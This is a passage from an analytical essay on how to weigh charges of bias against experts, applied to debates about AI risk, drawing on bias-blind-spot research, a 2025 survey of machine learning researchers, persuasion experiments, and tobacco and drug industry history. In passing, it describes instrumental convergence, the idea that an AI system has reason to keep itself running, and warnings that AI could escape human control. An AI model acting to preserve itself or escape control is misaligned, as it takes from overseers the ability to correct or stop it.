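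Claiming neutrality or identifying a biasing factor requires judging who is biased, which people do poorly. They tend to see more bias in others than in themselves, a tendency called the **bias blind spot**. According to Ballantyne, direct tests by psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross in 2002 confirmed that it is widespread.

He traces people's tendency to see others as more biased than themselves partly to the evidence they use. They judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward, which usually doesn't reveal bias. Sharing what people were thinking doesn't solve the problem. In some experiments, observers read and listened to detailed reports of other people's thoughts and believed them, but still thought those people were more biased than themselves.

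People also tend to assume that they see the world as it is, so when a well-informed person disagrees with them, they tend to put it down to bias. American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq attributed more self-interest to the US president than supporters did. Finally, people like to think well of themselves. In one study, 94 per cent of college teachers rated their own work above average. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the blind spot comes from a failure of self-knowledge and how much from the way people interpret researchers' questions.

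Ballantyne compares someone who knows about the blind spot to a pilot flying above 10,000 feet who knows that thin air can impair her reasoning without her noticing. Her fuel calculation looks fine to her, but it would also look fine if she were impaired, so she needs an oxygen detector. A person who claims to be neutral likewise needs some evidence other than feeling neutral. Good evidence is hard to find. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's own first judgement, but this can backfire and leave people more convinced than before.

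When people identify a biasing factor in someone else, they sometimes overestimate how biased that person is, and they rarely look for anything that might offset the bias, such as the person's training. For example, a critic who notes that a researcher works for an AI company may not ask whether outsiders checked her results.

Ballantyne concludes that we can dismiss our opponents less often than we would like, and should therefore hold many controversial opinions less confidently. He still allows debunking in easy cases, such as those of Aksel's father and climate scientists funded by the oil industry.

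Alexander is more hopeful about examining one's own biases, because he thinks a person knows better than a stranger which ones to worry about. Ballantyne's evidence counts against this if the person relies on introspection, but Alexander's own remedy doesn't rely on it alone. He suspected that unpleasant encounters with communists had prejudiced him against communism, so he read more communist books. An AI engineer could read the best case for catastrophic risk, and a safety researcher the best case against it, without first working out how biased they are.

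### Who goes into the field

When nearly everyone in a profession says what suits the profession, the reason may be that it attracted people who already agreed, rather than the dishonesty outsiders often suspect. Most people who work on AI risk were convinced by the argument that AI is dangerous before they took the job. Most people who build AI either were not convinced or did not think the argument was a reason to stay away.

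Suppose 1,000 machine learning students read the case for AI risk and 100 find it convincing. Thirty of those 100 go into safety research, as do nine of the other 900, so about 77 per cent of the new safety researchers are convinced. Ten of the convinced students and 360 of the others join AI companies, so only about 3 per cent of the new company staff are convinced. Nobody has lied or changed their mind because of their salary, but an outsider who asks only safety researchers or only company staff will get a badly distorted picture of what people think after reading the argument.

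The mistake is to count only the people whom the argument moved in one direction, as a company might publish only the test its safeguard passed. Ballantyne makes a similar point about trials. A juror knows that a lawyer will look for experts who support her client, so the juror may trust those experts less even if each one is impartial.

Selection can be told from dishonesty because people who chose a field for their beliefs say the same things in private as in public, which dishonest people don't. If a salary changed someone's views, the change should appear after she took the job. By that test, the warnings that AI company leaders gave before they had companies fit selection better than a sales tactic. Outsiders can learn more from people who come to disagree with most of their colleagues, such as a safety researcher who comes to think the danger is small or an engineer who becomes alarmed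 after years of building models, especially if they explain what changed their minds.

The survey in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) shows how hard it is to separate knowledge from selection. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 answered. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety. While 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

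People who knew the ideas of AI safety tended to be more worried. One of these ideas is scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15 per cent of those who knew the concept well or fairly well agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of those who knew it less well. Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to keep itself running. Familiarity with it had a weak correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

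Field thinks skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, which would mean that people who learn the arguments find them persuasive. But people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it, and those who find it silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Familiarity and concern would therefore be correlated under either explanation.

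One part of the survey could have helped to separate the two. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short passages, including an ordinary news article as a baseline, and asked for their opinions before and after reading. Opinions changed little, and the changes were not statistically significant. This doesn't support the idea that exposure persuades, but the test was weak because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, and a few minutes of reading is very different from years of study.

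Only one in ten of those emailed replied, and people interested in safety may also have been more likely to reply. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. They agreed much less than the academics did that risks are overstated (an average of 1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27), so even this small group could account for a good part of such a weak correlation.

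### Which arguments people bother to write

Even if everybody reasons honestly, the published arguments can favour one side. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to spend years setting out the argument, answering objections and repairing weak steps. Someone who finds the idea far-fetched is more likely to write a short dismissal and go back to her own work. After twenty years, a newcomer may find a long, careful case on one side and a few impatient essays on the other. That contrast is poor evidence that the danger is real, since the difference in effort could have produced it even if the danger were small.

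Companies that expect regulation to reduce their sales have a financial motive to pay people to find faults in the case for AI risk. But they may gain more by paying for arguments about the cost of regulation, because those arguments can win a political fight without anyone having to show that AI will stay under control.

The longer case may have gaps that nobody has yet pointed out in print, as the early case for a fast take-off did. The lack of a good reply is stronger evidence for the case if capable opponents have spent years looking for one. Funders could pay able skeptics to write the best opposing case they can.

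### When a bias charge is useful

A bias charge can still help a listener decide how much to trust someone. It has to meet four conditions.

To correct for a bias, we need to know its direction. A father tends to overrate his son. The direction is harder to determine for a safety researcher at an AI company. Her shares in the company may lose value if the public thinks AI is dangerous, and her team may lose its budget if her managers think AI is safe. Until we know which matters more to her, we can't tell from her interests whether to adjust her estimate of the risk up or down.

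We also need to know roughly how far the bias shifts what the person says. If Aksel's father usually adds half a point out of ten to his son's score, his bias matters in a close contest but hardly matters if he puts Aksel three points ahead. Slate Star Codex accepts bias charges that come with numbers, such as the share of social scientists who are registered Democrats, but that share doesn't measure how far bias shifts their findings.

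Sometimes we can measure an error directly. As a safety researcher, Field might want to make skeptics look uninformed, and the paper's abstract overstates their ignorance. It gives 21 per cent as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The detailed results show that 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. A reader can correct the mistake without knowing whether it came from bias or haste.

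A charge of bias should also distinguish between the parties. If Kirsten's mother is sitting on the other side and says that Kirsten played better, the father's bias is a reason to ask someone with no child in the contest, not to prefer the mother's opinion. Alexander similarly thinks it useful to say that we should trust drug studies from independent laboratories over those from drug companies, because the listener then has a better source to turn to. Saying that all economists are biased towards capitalism doesn't give the listener an alternative.

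Finally, evidence of bias must not depend on the disputed question. Someone who argues "No honest expert could be this calm about AI, so the company must have bought him" is assuming that calm is unreasonable, which is the point at issue. This argument fails for the same reason as the first method Ballantyne considered. A record of undisclosed payments from the company would be evidence of bias whether or not AI is dangerous.

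These conditions also explain why two sides that can accuse each other of bias may still deserve different amounts of trust. The stranger next to Aksel's father might be biased too, perhaps because he prefers the violin to the piano, but it would be foolish to discount both opinions equally. Research on the blind spot shows that people generally underestimate their own biases, not that everyone is equally biased. If listeners decide that mutual accusations cancel out, the more biased side benefits, so it has a reason to keep accusing its critics.

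The conditions are easier to meet when an AI company makes a specific claim, such as that a particular model is safe enough to release next month, than when it talks about catastrophic risk in general. The company wants the sales, so we know the direction of its bias, and how its past assurances turned out gives some idea of the size. If outside testers are paid the same whatever they find and have no other stake in the result, they don't share that bias. We can establish all of this without knowing whether the model is safe. It is then reasonable to discount the company's word more than the testers', even if the company can point to some other bias the testers have.

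## Experiments on attacks against motives and attacks against evidence

Listeners have good reason to consider what a speaker gains when they have only the speaker's word, but much less reason when they can check the argument. Several experiments have tested what people actually do, mostly using claims about medicine or biology. The experiments differ in how much the participants could check.

### Attacking a scientist's motives or his data

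Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, compared six ways of attacking a scientific claim. They tested 439 American college students, then repeated the experiment with 199 American adults. They invented the claims or chose obscure ones so that participants wouldn't already have firm opinions. In one claim, a Dr. Martinez at the University of Oklahoma said that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

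Each participant rated 12 claims on a six-point scale, from strongly favour (1) to strongly oppose (6). The researchers added another 12 items to hide the purpose of the study. Six of the 12 claims stood alone, and each of the other six came with a different kind of attack. Participants had to rate the truth of the claim, not the scientist or his methods. The researchers compared each rating with the average for the same claim when it stood alone.

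| Attack | What participants read about Dr. Martinez | Loss of support, students | Loss of support, adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | His study had no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Misconduct in this research | Investigators found that he fabricated some of the data | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Misconduct in earlier research | Investigators found that he fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
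| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Education | His university had a reputation for very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Sloppiness | Many researchers in his field think he is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The conflict of interest reduced support for the claim about as much as the missing control group did, although the researchers had expected attacks on the evidence to reduce it more than purely personal ones. Attacks on the scientist's competence had no statistically significant effect in either experiment.

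Barnes and colleagues found no significant difference between attacks on conflicts of interest and attacks on the evidence, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that the two have the same impact. A real difference can go undetected if an experiment has too few participants. They calculated that they had enough participants to detect whether each attack had any effect, but not whether they had enough to detect a difference between two attacks. Comparing six attacks also meant testing 15 pairs, so they used a stricter threshold than usual to avoid false positives, which made real differences easier to miss.

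Among the adults, the conflict attack lowered scores by 0.26 points more than the evidence attack. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations is consistent with anything from no difference to about half a point, which would be large given that the effects themselves are below one point. The student experiment was larger and narrows the range to about a quarter of a point in either direction. To show that two attacks are equally effective, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible and then show that the real one is smaller.

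It is also unclear whether the participants made a mistake. They saw a scientist's claim but none of his data or reasoning, so they had only his testimony. Eight years of payments from the manufacturer are relevant to how much to trust that testimony.

The size of the drop fits this reading. In one of the paper's examples, a claim averaged 3.03 without any attack, slightly on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5. A shift of 0.6 toward disbelief would bring it to about 3.6. That is a move from mild belief to almost no opinion, which is reasonable if the scientist's testimony turns out to be weak evidence. Someone who committed the genetic fallacy would have rejected the claim.

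The participants may still have weighed the attacks badly against each other. The foot powder study had no control group, so it provides almost no evidence about cancer, whereas a paid consultant may well have run a sound study. Careful readers should therefore have lowered their ratings at least as much for the missing control group as for the payments, and probably more. On average, the adults lowered theirs more for the payments. Barnes and colleagues think it unlikely that the adults failed to understand how serious the flaw was, because earlier research found that even adolescents can spot such flaws, and here the text pointed them out.

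The weak effect of the competence attacks is harder to defend. A careless scientist's claims, like a biased one's, are poor evidence because they will often be false. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people distinguish a scientist's ability from his honesty and goodwill, and react more strongly to doubts about the last two. But the attacks also differed in how specific they were. Participants learned which company paid Dr. Martinez, but only that unnamed colleagues thought him sloppy. A more specific charge of incompetence, such as a list of his past errors, might have had a stronger effect.

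Campaigners already rely heavily on charges of this kind. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91 per cent of anti-vaccine websites claim conflicts of interest are widespread in medicine.

### Physicians who could see the methods

Doctors reading a summary of a drug trial don't have to rely only on the scientist's word, because the summary describes how the researchers ran the trial. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested whether funding still affects doctors' judgement when they have that information.

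The researchers approached 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part. Each read three abstracts of invented trials of invented drugs for high blood fats, diabetes and angina. The trials had high, medium or low rigour, depending on features such as randomisation, sample size and how many patients dropped out. Each abstract gave no source of funding, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as the funder, or named a large drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

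The doctors were good at telling strong trials from weak ones and had more confidence in the strong ones, but they trusted company-funded trials less than others of the same rigour. According to BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012), a trade-press report, they were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, reports the researchers' concern that doctors placed less trust in even large, well-designed trials when a company funded them. The researchers thought that rigour, rather than funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of a trial's credibility.

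The study appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose editor at the time, Jeffrey Drazen, took the same position in an editorial, "Believe the Data". He wanted readers to judge a trial by its design, the quality of its data and analysis, and the fairness of its reporting.

An abstract describes a trial's design, but readers can't tell from it whether the company withheld data, left other trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* argues that discounting industry trials is rational to the extent that such problems are more common in them. It adds that a collection of known scandals doesn't show how much more common they are, so the right discount is uncertain. The doctors were like a reader who sees one passed safety test and doesn't know how many others the company ran. They had good reason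 to apply some discount, but the experiment can't show whether theirs was too large.

The researchers proposed ways to reduce the need for one. They wanted companies to avoid selective reporting, share protocols and data, and have independent reviewers assess the outcomes. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, similarly suggested that drug companies could gain trust by sharing data and methods more systematically.

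Three of the study's nine authors reported payments from drug companies or the industry's trade association, and their criticism of doctors who discount industry research suited the industry. The Incidental Economist mentions these conflicts of interest only for the irony and does not think they make the study less credible.

Other experiments with doctors found little or no discount for industry funding. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) sent Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an invented antipsychotic drug. Some versions named a company that had funded the trial and employed the trial's second author as a consultant, and others disclosed no funding. On average, the psychiatrists rated the funded versions 4.64 out of 10 for credibility and the others 4.76. The margin of error rules out a drop of more than about half a point.

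On average, the psychiatrists gave a score of 8 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence study results, but they didn't apply this belief to the abstract they read. They did distrust favorable results, rating the trial 4.29 when the new drug beat an established one and 5.10 when it did not.

Two differences between the experiments may explain why the American doctors reacted to funding and the Dutch ones didn't. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) mentions that Kesselheim's participants knew the study was about funding disclosure, so some may have given the answer they thought a careful doctor should give. Tijdink's participants knew only that theirs was about how psychiatrists evaluate research. The American doctors also read three abstracts with different funding, which made the contrast obvious, whereas each psychiatrist read one. In ordinary life,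 doctors are more likely to see a single disclosure at the bottom of a page, as the psychiatrists did.

*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, likewise found no evidence that disclosure greatly affected their confidence in a trial's conclusions. The Incidental Economist mentions studies in which patients even trusted their doctors more after learning of the doctors' financial ties, perhaps because the admission seemed honest.

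### When the critic has the stake

News reports often give a scientist's finding and then quote someone who disputes it. If the finding would cost the critic money, readers should give the criticism less weight and so believe the finding more. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers do this.

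Participants read 16 short news articles in which a scientist made a claim taken from a real headline in *Nature* or *Science*. A second expert then called the findings "debatable" without giving a reason. In half the articles, this critic had a stake, such as a rival theory to defend or a job at a company that made weight-loss pills. The researchers also varied whether the critic worked in the relevant field. After each article, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the original scientist and how much they believed the claim.

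The first experiment used 105 Australian psychology students. Their belief in the claim averaged 6.06 when the critic had a stake and 5.67 when he had none, so they slightly discounted the critic with a stake. The results section also reports a small but statistically significant effect on trust in the original scientist, which averaged 6.32 when the critic had a stake and 6.05 when he didn't. The paper's abstract says there was no effect on trust, but the detailed figures are the better guide. They also show that only students with greater scientific literacy reacted to the critic's stake.

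The other two experiments found no overall effect of the critic's stake on trust in the scientist or belief in the claim. One recruited 110 people online from 22 countries, and the other recruited 105 online in Australia. The critic's expertise mattered in all three experiments. In the second Australian group, for example, average belief in the claim was 6.83 when the critic came from another field and 6.37 when he was a specialist.

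That group also rated their trust in the critic, which averaged 4.95 when he had no stake and 3.96 when he had one. Participants noticed the conflict and trusted him less, but didn't believe the claim he was attacking any more than before. Someone who reads that an AI executive has dismissed a scientist's warning might likewise distrust the executive but still doubt the warning.

Differences between the studies may explain why Barnes and colleagues, by contrast, found that a conflict of interest clearly affected belief. Their participants read a separate sentence about payments to the only person supporting the claim. In the news articles, the conflict appeared in a few words about the critic's employer or views, and some readers missed it. When van Antwerpen and colleagues asked about it in the third experiment, participants answered correctly for about 12 of the 16 articles, compared with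 about 14 for the question about expertise. The critic also gave no argument, so readers had less to discount. A conflict of interest might have a different effect if the critic gave detailed objections.

### Hostile comments online

People often come across attacks on motives in comments under a post. Two exploratory studies looked at Facebook posts about homeopathy, genetically modified organisms, refugee crime and childhood vaccination. Some comments attacked the motives of the researchers behind a claim, while others attacked their methods or expertise or said the topic was too complex for such a claim. Attacks on motives lowered the researchers' perceived integrity more than the other comments did, but left their perceived expertise unchanged. The type of comment affected the claim's credibility only when an expert had written the comment. Readers judged the comments, claims and researchers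 differently depending on their existing views on the topic.

General hostility seems to be less harmful than an accusation about motives. *When The Public Disagrees*, a preprint, describes an online experiment in which 301 people read scientists' posts followed by neutral, critical or angry comments. According to its abstract, angry comments significantly reduced trust in the scientists, but the journal version of what appears to be the same experiment found no overall effect of the comments on trust or on the credibility of the posts. The comments rejected the claim that COVID-19 has lasting effects but did not accuse the scientists of anything. When the comments were angry, readers rated scientists who cited studies higher for integrity than scientists who told a personal story (5.80 against 5.43 out of 7). This result is tentative because it was one of many comparisons, but it suggests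 that citing evidence may offer some protection.

### Warning people that a chatbot is biased

In most of these experiments, the speaker gave few reasons or none. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a charge of bias against ChatGPT, which argued at some length. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. The researchers told ChatGPT to persuade each participant of the economists' view without making anything up. Each conversation lasted three rounds.

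Before the arguments began, one group saw a blank screen. A second read that AI systems can be biased, without saying in which direction. A third read that ChatGPT had learned from text slanted against the participant's own party. A fourth read the same message along with facts about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other side. Because both charges of partisan bias came before the arguments, the experiment tested poisoning the well.

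| What participants read beforehand | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| ChatGPT's training text slants against your party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's politics and a photograph | 0.86 | 28% |

The general warning about bias had almost no effect, which is sensible, since it didn't specify a direction to correct for. The partisan messages did have an effect, but adding the material about Altman to the charge about the training text made little difference. Of the participants who read the stronger message, 22 per cent abandoned their original belief altogether, compared with 34 per cent of those who read nothing beforehand.

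The researchers gave each group evidence that the company's leader, Altman, favoured the other side, using only true statements and genuine photographs. They told Republicans that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given money to Democrats, and they told Democrats that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

The warned participants kept listening. Those who saw the stronger message wrote more and argued back more than the control group, and showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot without engaging. ChatGPT also kept more than 70 per cent of its persuasive effect. The arguments therefore still mattered a good deal to people who had reason to distrust their source, as they should if people can partly check them.

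It is harder to say whether losing the other 28 per cent was a mistake. Participants could follow the reasoning about tax cuts, but in three rounds they had to take some facts on trust, and a biased speaker might choose facts that suit its side. However, ChatGPT was defending the view of most academic economists, so the charge of bias kept some people further from expert opinion on these questions.

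The messages also accused the chatbot of political bias rather than of having something to gain from being believed, and people may react more strongly to party loyalty than to a financial motive. An AI company's warning about catastrophe could raise either suspicion, or both if the company's leaders have taken sides in politics.

### An experiment on AI risk warnings

None of these experiments used a warning about AI risk. Their results may not apply to such warnings, especially those of Barnes and colleagues, who chose topics on which people had no opinion. Many people already have views about AI and the companies that make it, and existing views mattered a great deal in the studies of online comments.

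A direct test could begin with four groups, all of which would read that the head of an invented AI company has warned that advanced AI could escape human control. Two of the groups would also read his argument, in steps that an ordinary reader can follow. One group that read the argument and one that did not would then learn that his shares would rise if the government restricted his competitors. If people reason well, this news should lower belief in the warning considerably among those who have only his word, and much less among those who can check the argument.

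That comparison would need about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a modest gap of a fifth of a standard deviation between the two drops in belief. None of the experiments described here was that big.

A fifth group that read no warning would serve as a baseline. If the charge lowered belief back to this group's level, participants would have given the warning no weight. If it lowered belief further, they would have treated the warning as evidence that AI is safe.

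Other groups could read an objection to the argument, so researchers could compare an attack on motives with an attack on reasoning. Still others could read the same executive's assurance that AI is safe and be told that his shares would fall if people thought it was dangerous. Participants who discount the warning but accept the assurance would be applying the motive argument selectively. The researchers should record participants' opinions of AI beforehand, because selective discounting probably depends on them. They should also ask separately whether the danger is real, whether the executive believes what he says and whether he would profit, because an accusation that he profits may change people's answers to all three.

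Even this design would not show how much discounting is correct, because participants would not know how reliable the speaker is. Researchers could give them the figures from the invented example of a speaker who profits from warning, where the right estimate of the danger after a warning is 27 per cent. A participant who answered 10 per cent would be giving the motive too much weight, and one who answered 60 per cent too little.

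## Industry reassurance about tobacco and drugs

Nobody yet has figures on how often AI companies' assurances prove false, but researchers have measured how much commercial interests biased what scientists published about tobacco and medicines. The best-known case is the cigarette industry, which Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts with AI companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*.

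### What the cigarette companies said and knew

Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950. Newspapers then reported further evidence from experiments on mice. In December 1953, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John Hill, convinced them that supporting science would be better than shunning it.

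The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, whose office was in the Empire State Building, one floor below the firm's own. In January 1954, the committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* appeared as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans.

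In the advertisement, the companies conceded that doctors "of professional standing" had done the mouse experiments, but said that researchers in the field did not consider the experiments conclusive. They said there was no proof that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and that the statistics could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life. They then gave their own word: "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." They promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", with advice from scientists who had no interest in the industry. The advertisement gave the committee's address but did not mention Hill & Knowlton.

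Some of the companies' own scientists had already reached a different view. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 scientific papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. A British American Tobacco scientist who visited leading researchers in the United States and Canada reported in 1958 that all but one of them believed smoking causes lung cancer. In 1962 another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, called the evidence against smoking "overwhelming" and wrote that much of his department's data remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogens or patentable material.

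These papers show what some of the scientists believed, but some executives may have believed otherwise. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, said many officials in 1953 thought the charges would eventually prove false. That is plausible for 1953 but much less so for 1998, when the chairman of Philip Morris was asked whether anyone had died from smoking cigarettes and said he did not know.

The public saw almost none of this until people sued. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how whistle-blowers circulated internal documents in the mid-1990s and how legal settlements in 1998 released millions more. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled against the companies in a racketeering case and ordered them to publish statements correcting their deceptions. The first of these statements reached television and major newspapers in November 2017, after years of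 appeals, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

### What a reader could have inferred in 1954

A smoker who read the Frank Statement could not see Teague's survey, but she could see that cigarette companies had signed the advertisement. They would very probably have called cigarettes safe even if they were not. Suppose the chance of such an advertisement was 1 if cigarettes were harmless and 0.9 if they caused cancer. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, and a reader who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should have moved to a 53 per cent chance that cigarettes were harmless. In a Gallup poll that month, 41 per cent of people said they thought smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and the companies' word gave them almost no reason to change their minds.

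The advertisement gave nobody a reason to become more worried either. A company with a harmless product would have bought the same advertisement, so anyone who concluded from the sponsors' names alone that cigarettes cause cancer would have committed the genetic fallacy, even though the conclusion was true.

The rest of the advertisement consisted of arguments that a careful reader could test. Lung cancer may have many causes, as the companies said, but smoking can still be one of them. Their point about statistics was stronger. If smokers are also more likely to live in polluted cities, for example, air pollution might explain their higher cancer rate. This objection deserved an answer no matter who raised it, and epidemiologists could answer it by comparing smokers and non-smokers who were alike in other respects.

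Outsiders could also check later whether the companies had kept their promise of research. In a 1960 court case, Clarence Cook Little, who chaired the committee's scientific advisory board, testified that it had done no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that the smoke caused cancer. His testimony showed that the committee was not investigating the question it had told 43 million people it would investigate. That was a much stronger reason for distrust than the fact that the companies sold cigarettes.

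By then official bodies were drawing conclusions from the epidemiology. *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes* quotes the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, who said in 1957 that excessive smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising in West Germany, dates the general acceptance of the risks to reports from London's Royal College of Physicians in 1962 and the Surgeon General in 1964. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first research on internal industry documents to 1995. Doctors therefore knew that smoking was deadly about thirty years before anyone outside the industry could show what the companies had known. The documents proved deceit, which mattered greatly in court, but the medical case against cigarettes did not depend on them.

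### Reviews of passive smoking

From the 1970s the dispute moved to passive smoking. Scientists who reviewed the evidence disagreed about whether it was dangerous. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, investigated what distinguished the reviews that found a danger from those that found none.

The researchers collected 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995, using two medical databases and a database of symposium proceedings. They counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if the author was known to have received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored. Two trained assessors scored the quality of each review without knowing the study's hypotheses or who had written the review. The same assessors and one of the researchers classified each review's conclusion.

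Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 29 of them. Barnes and Bero then estimated how strongly each feature of a review predicted that conclusion, holding the other features constant. Bero's later chapter gives the full results.

| Feature of the review | Odds ratio for "not harmful" | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
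| Author affiliated with the tobacco industry | 88.4 | 16.4–476.5 |
| Quality score | 1.5 | below 0.1–67.5 |
| Not peer reviewed | 1.3 | 0.3–5.4 |
| About lung cancer, not other outcomes | 1.6 | 0.2–10.3 |
| About heart disease, not other outcomes | 1.6 | 0.2–14.7 |
| Year of publication | 1.1 | 0.9–1.3 |

Affiliation was the only statistically significant predictor. The study provides much less information about the other features because their intervals are so wide. The interval for quality runs from below 0.1 to 67.5, so quality could have made a large difference in either direction without the researchers detecting it.

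People often misreport the figure of 88.4. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reviews by affiliated authors were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful. That is impossible, because at least 13 per cent of the reviews by other authors (ten of at most 77) reached the same conclusion. Even if every review by an affiliated author had reached it, the rate would have been less than eight times as high.

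The figure is a ratio of odds, which can be far larger than a ratio of probabilities. In one possible split that fits the published totals, 29 of 31 affiliated reviews and 10 of 75 other reviews found no harm. The odds of finding no harm are then 29 to 2 for affiliated reviews and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94. The probabilities are 94 and 13 per cent, a ratio of about 7.

Those probabilities show that a denial from an affiliated author was very weak evidence that passive smoking was harmless. Later research found that it is harmful, so on these figures affiliated authors denied a real danger 94 per cent of the time. Even if they would always have denied an imaginary danger, the likelihood ratio of their denial is only 1.07. A denial from an unaffiliated author could have had a ratio of up to 7.5.

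The study cannot show that money changed anyone's mind. The companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, and the broad definition of affiliation would include a sincere doubter who had accepted an invitation to a sponsored symposium. This makes little difference to a reader trying to judge the danger from the reviews, because either way the published reviews contained more denials than they would have without the industry's involvement. Most readers could not have corrected for this, since three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

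### Drug trials

Tobacco is an extreme case. Drug companies are a more ordinary one, because they sell products that often work and run trials under rules that regulators enforce. In 2017, Lundh and colleagues reviewed the effects of industry funding for Cochrane, an international network that pools medical studies. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials covered by those papers at more than 8,000.

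Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64 per cent of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reported favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Only four papers compared findings on side effects, too few to show a clear difference.

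Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, who also worked on the passive smoking study, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). The review itself is more cautious, grading the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Part of the gap may also arise because companies that have seen early results pay for large trials only of their most promising drugs, in which case sponsored trials would succeed more often even if everyone ran them fairly.

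That explanation does not account for another of the review's findings, that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83). A better drug would improve both the results and the conclusions, but it would not cause authors to write conclusions that their results don't support. A reader can correct for this spin by reading the results and ignoring the summary.

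A ratio of 1.27 warrants a much smaller discount than the passive smoking reviews do. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent trials give favourable results for 80 per cent of those that work and 20 per cent of those that don't. A favourable trial then raises the probability that a drug works from 0.50 to 0.80. If sponsored trials produce 1.27 times as many favourable results, and all the extra ones are for drugs that don't work, a favourable result still raises the probability to 0.63. A favourable sponsored trial is therefore evidence that the drug works, though weaker evidence than a favourable independent trial. The experiments with physicians showed that doctors disagree about how much to discount sponsored trials.

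### How a study can mislead and still pass its quality checks

By the usual measures, the sponsored studies were at least as sound as the others. The Cochrane review found no difference in whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, how many patients dropped out, or whether the report left out some of the planned measurements. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

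These checks test whether a study answered its question fairly, but not whether the question was useful or whether the sponsor has other, unpublished studies.

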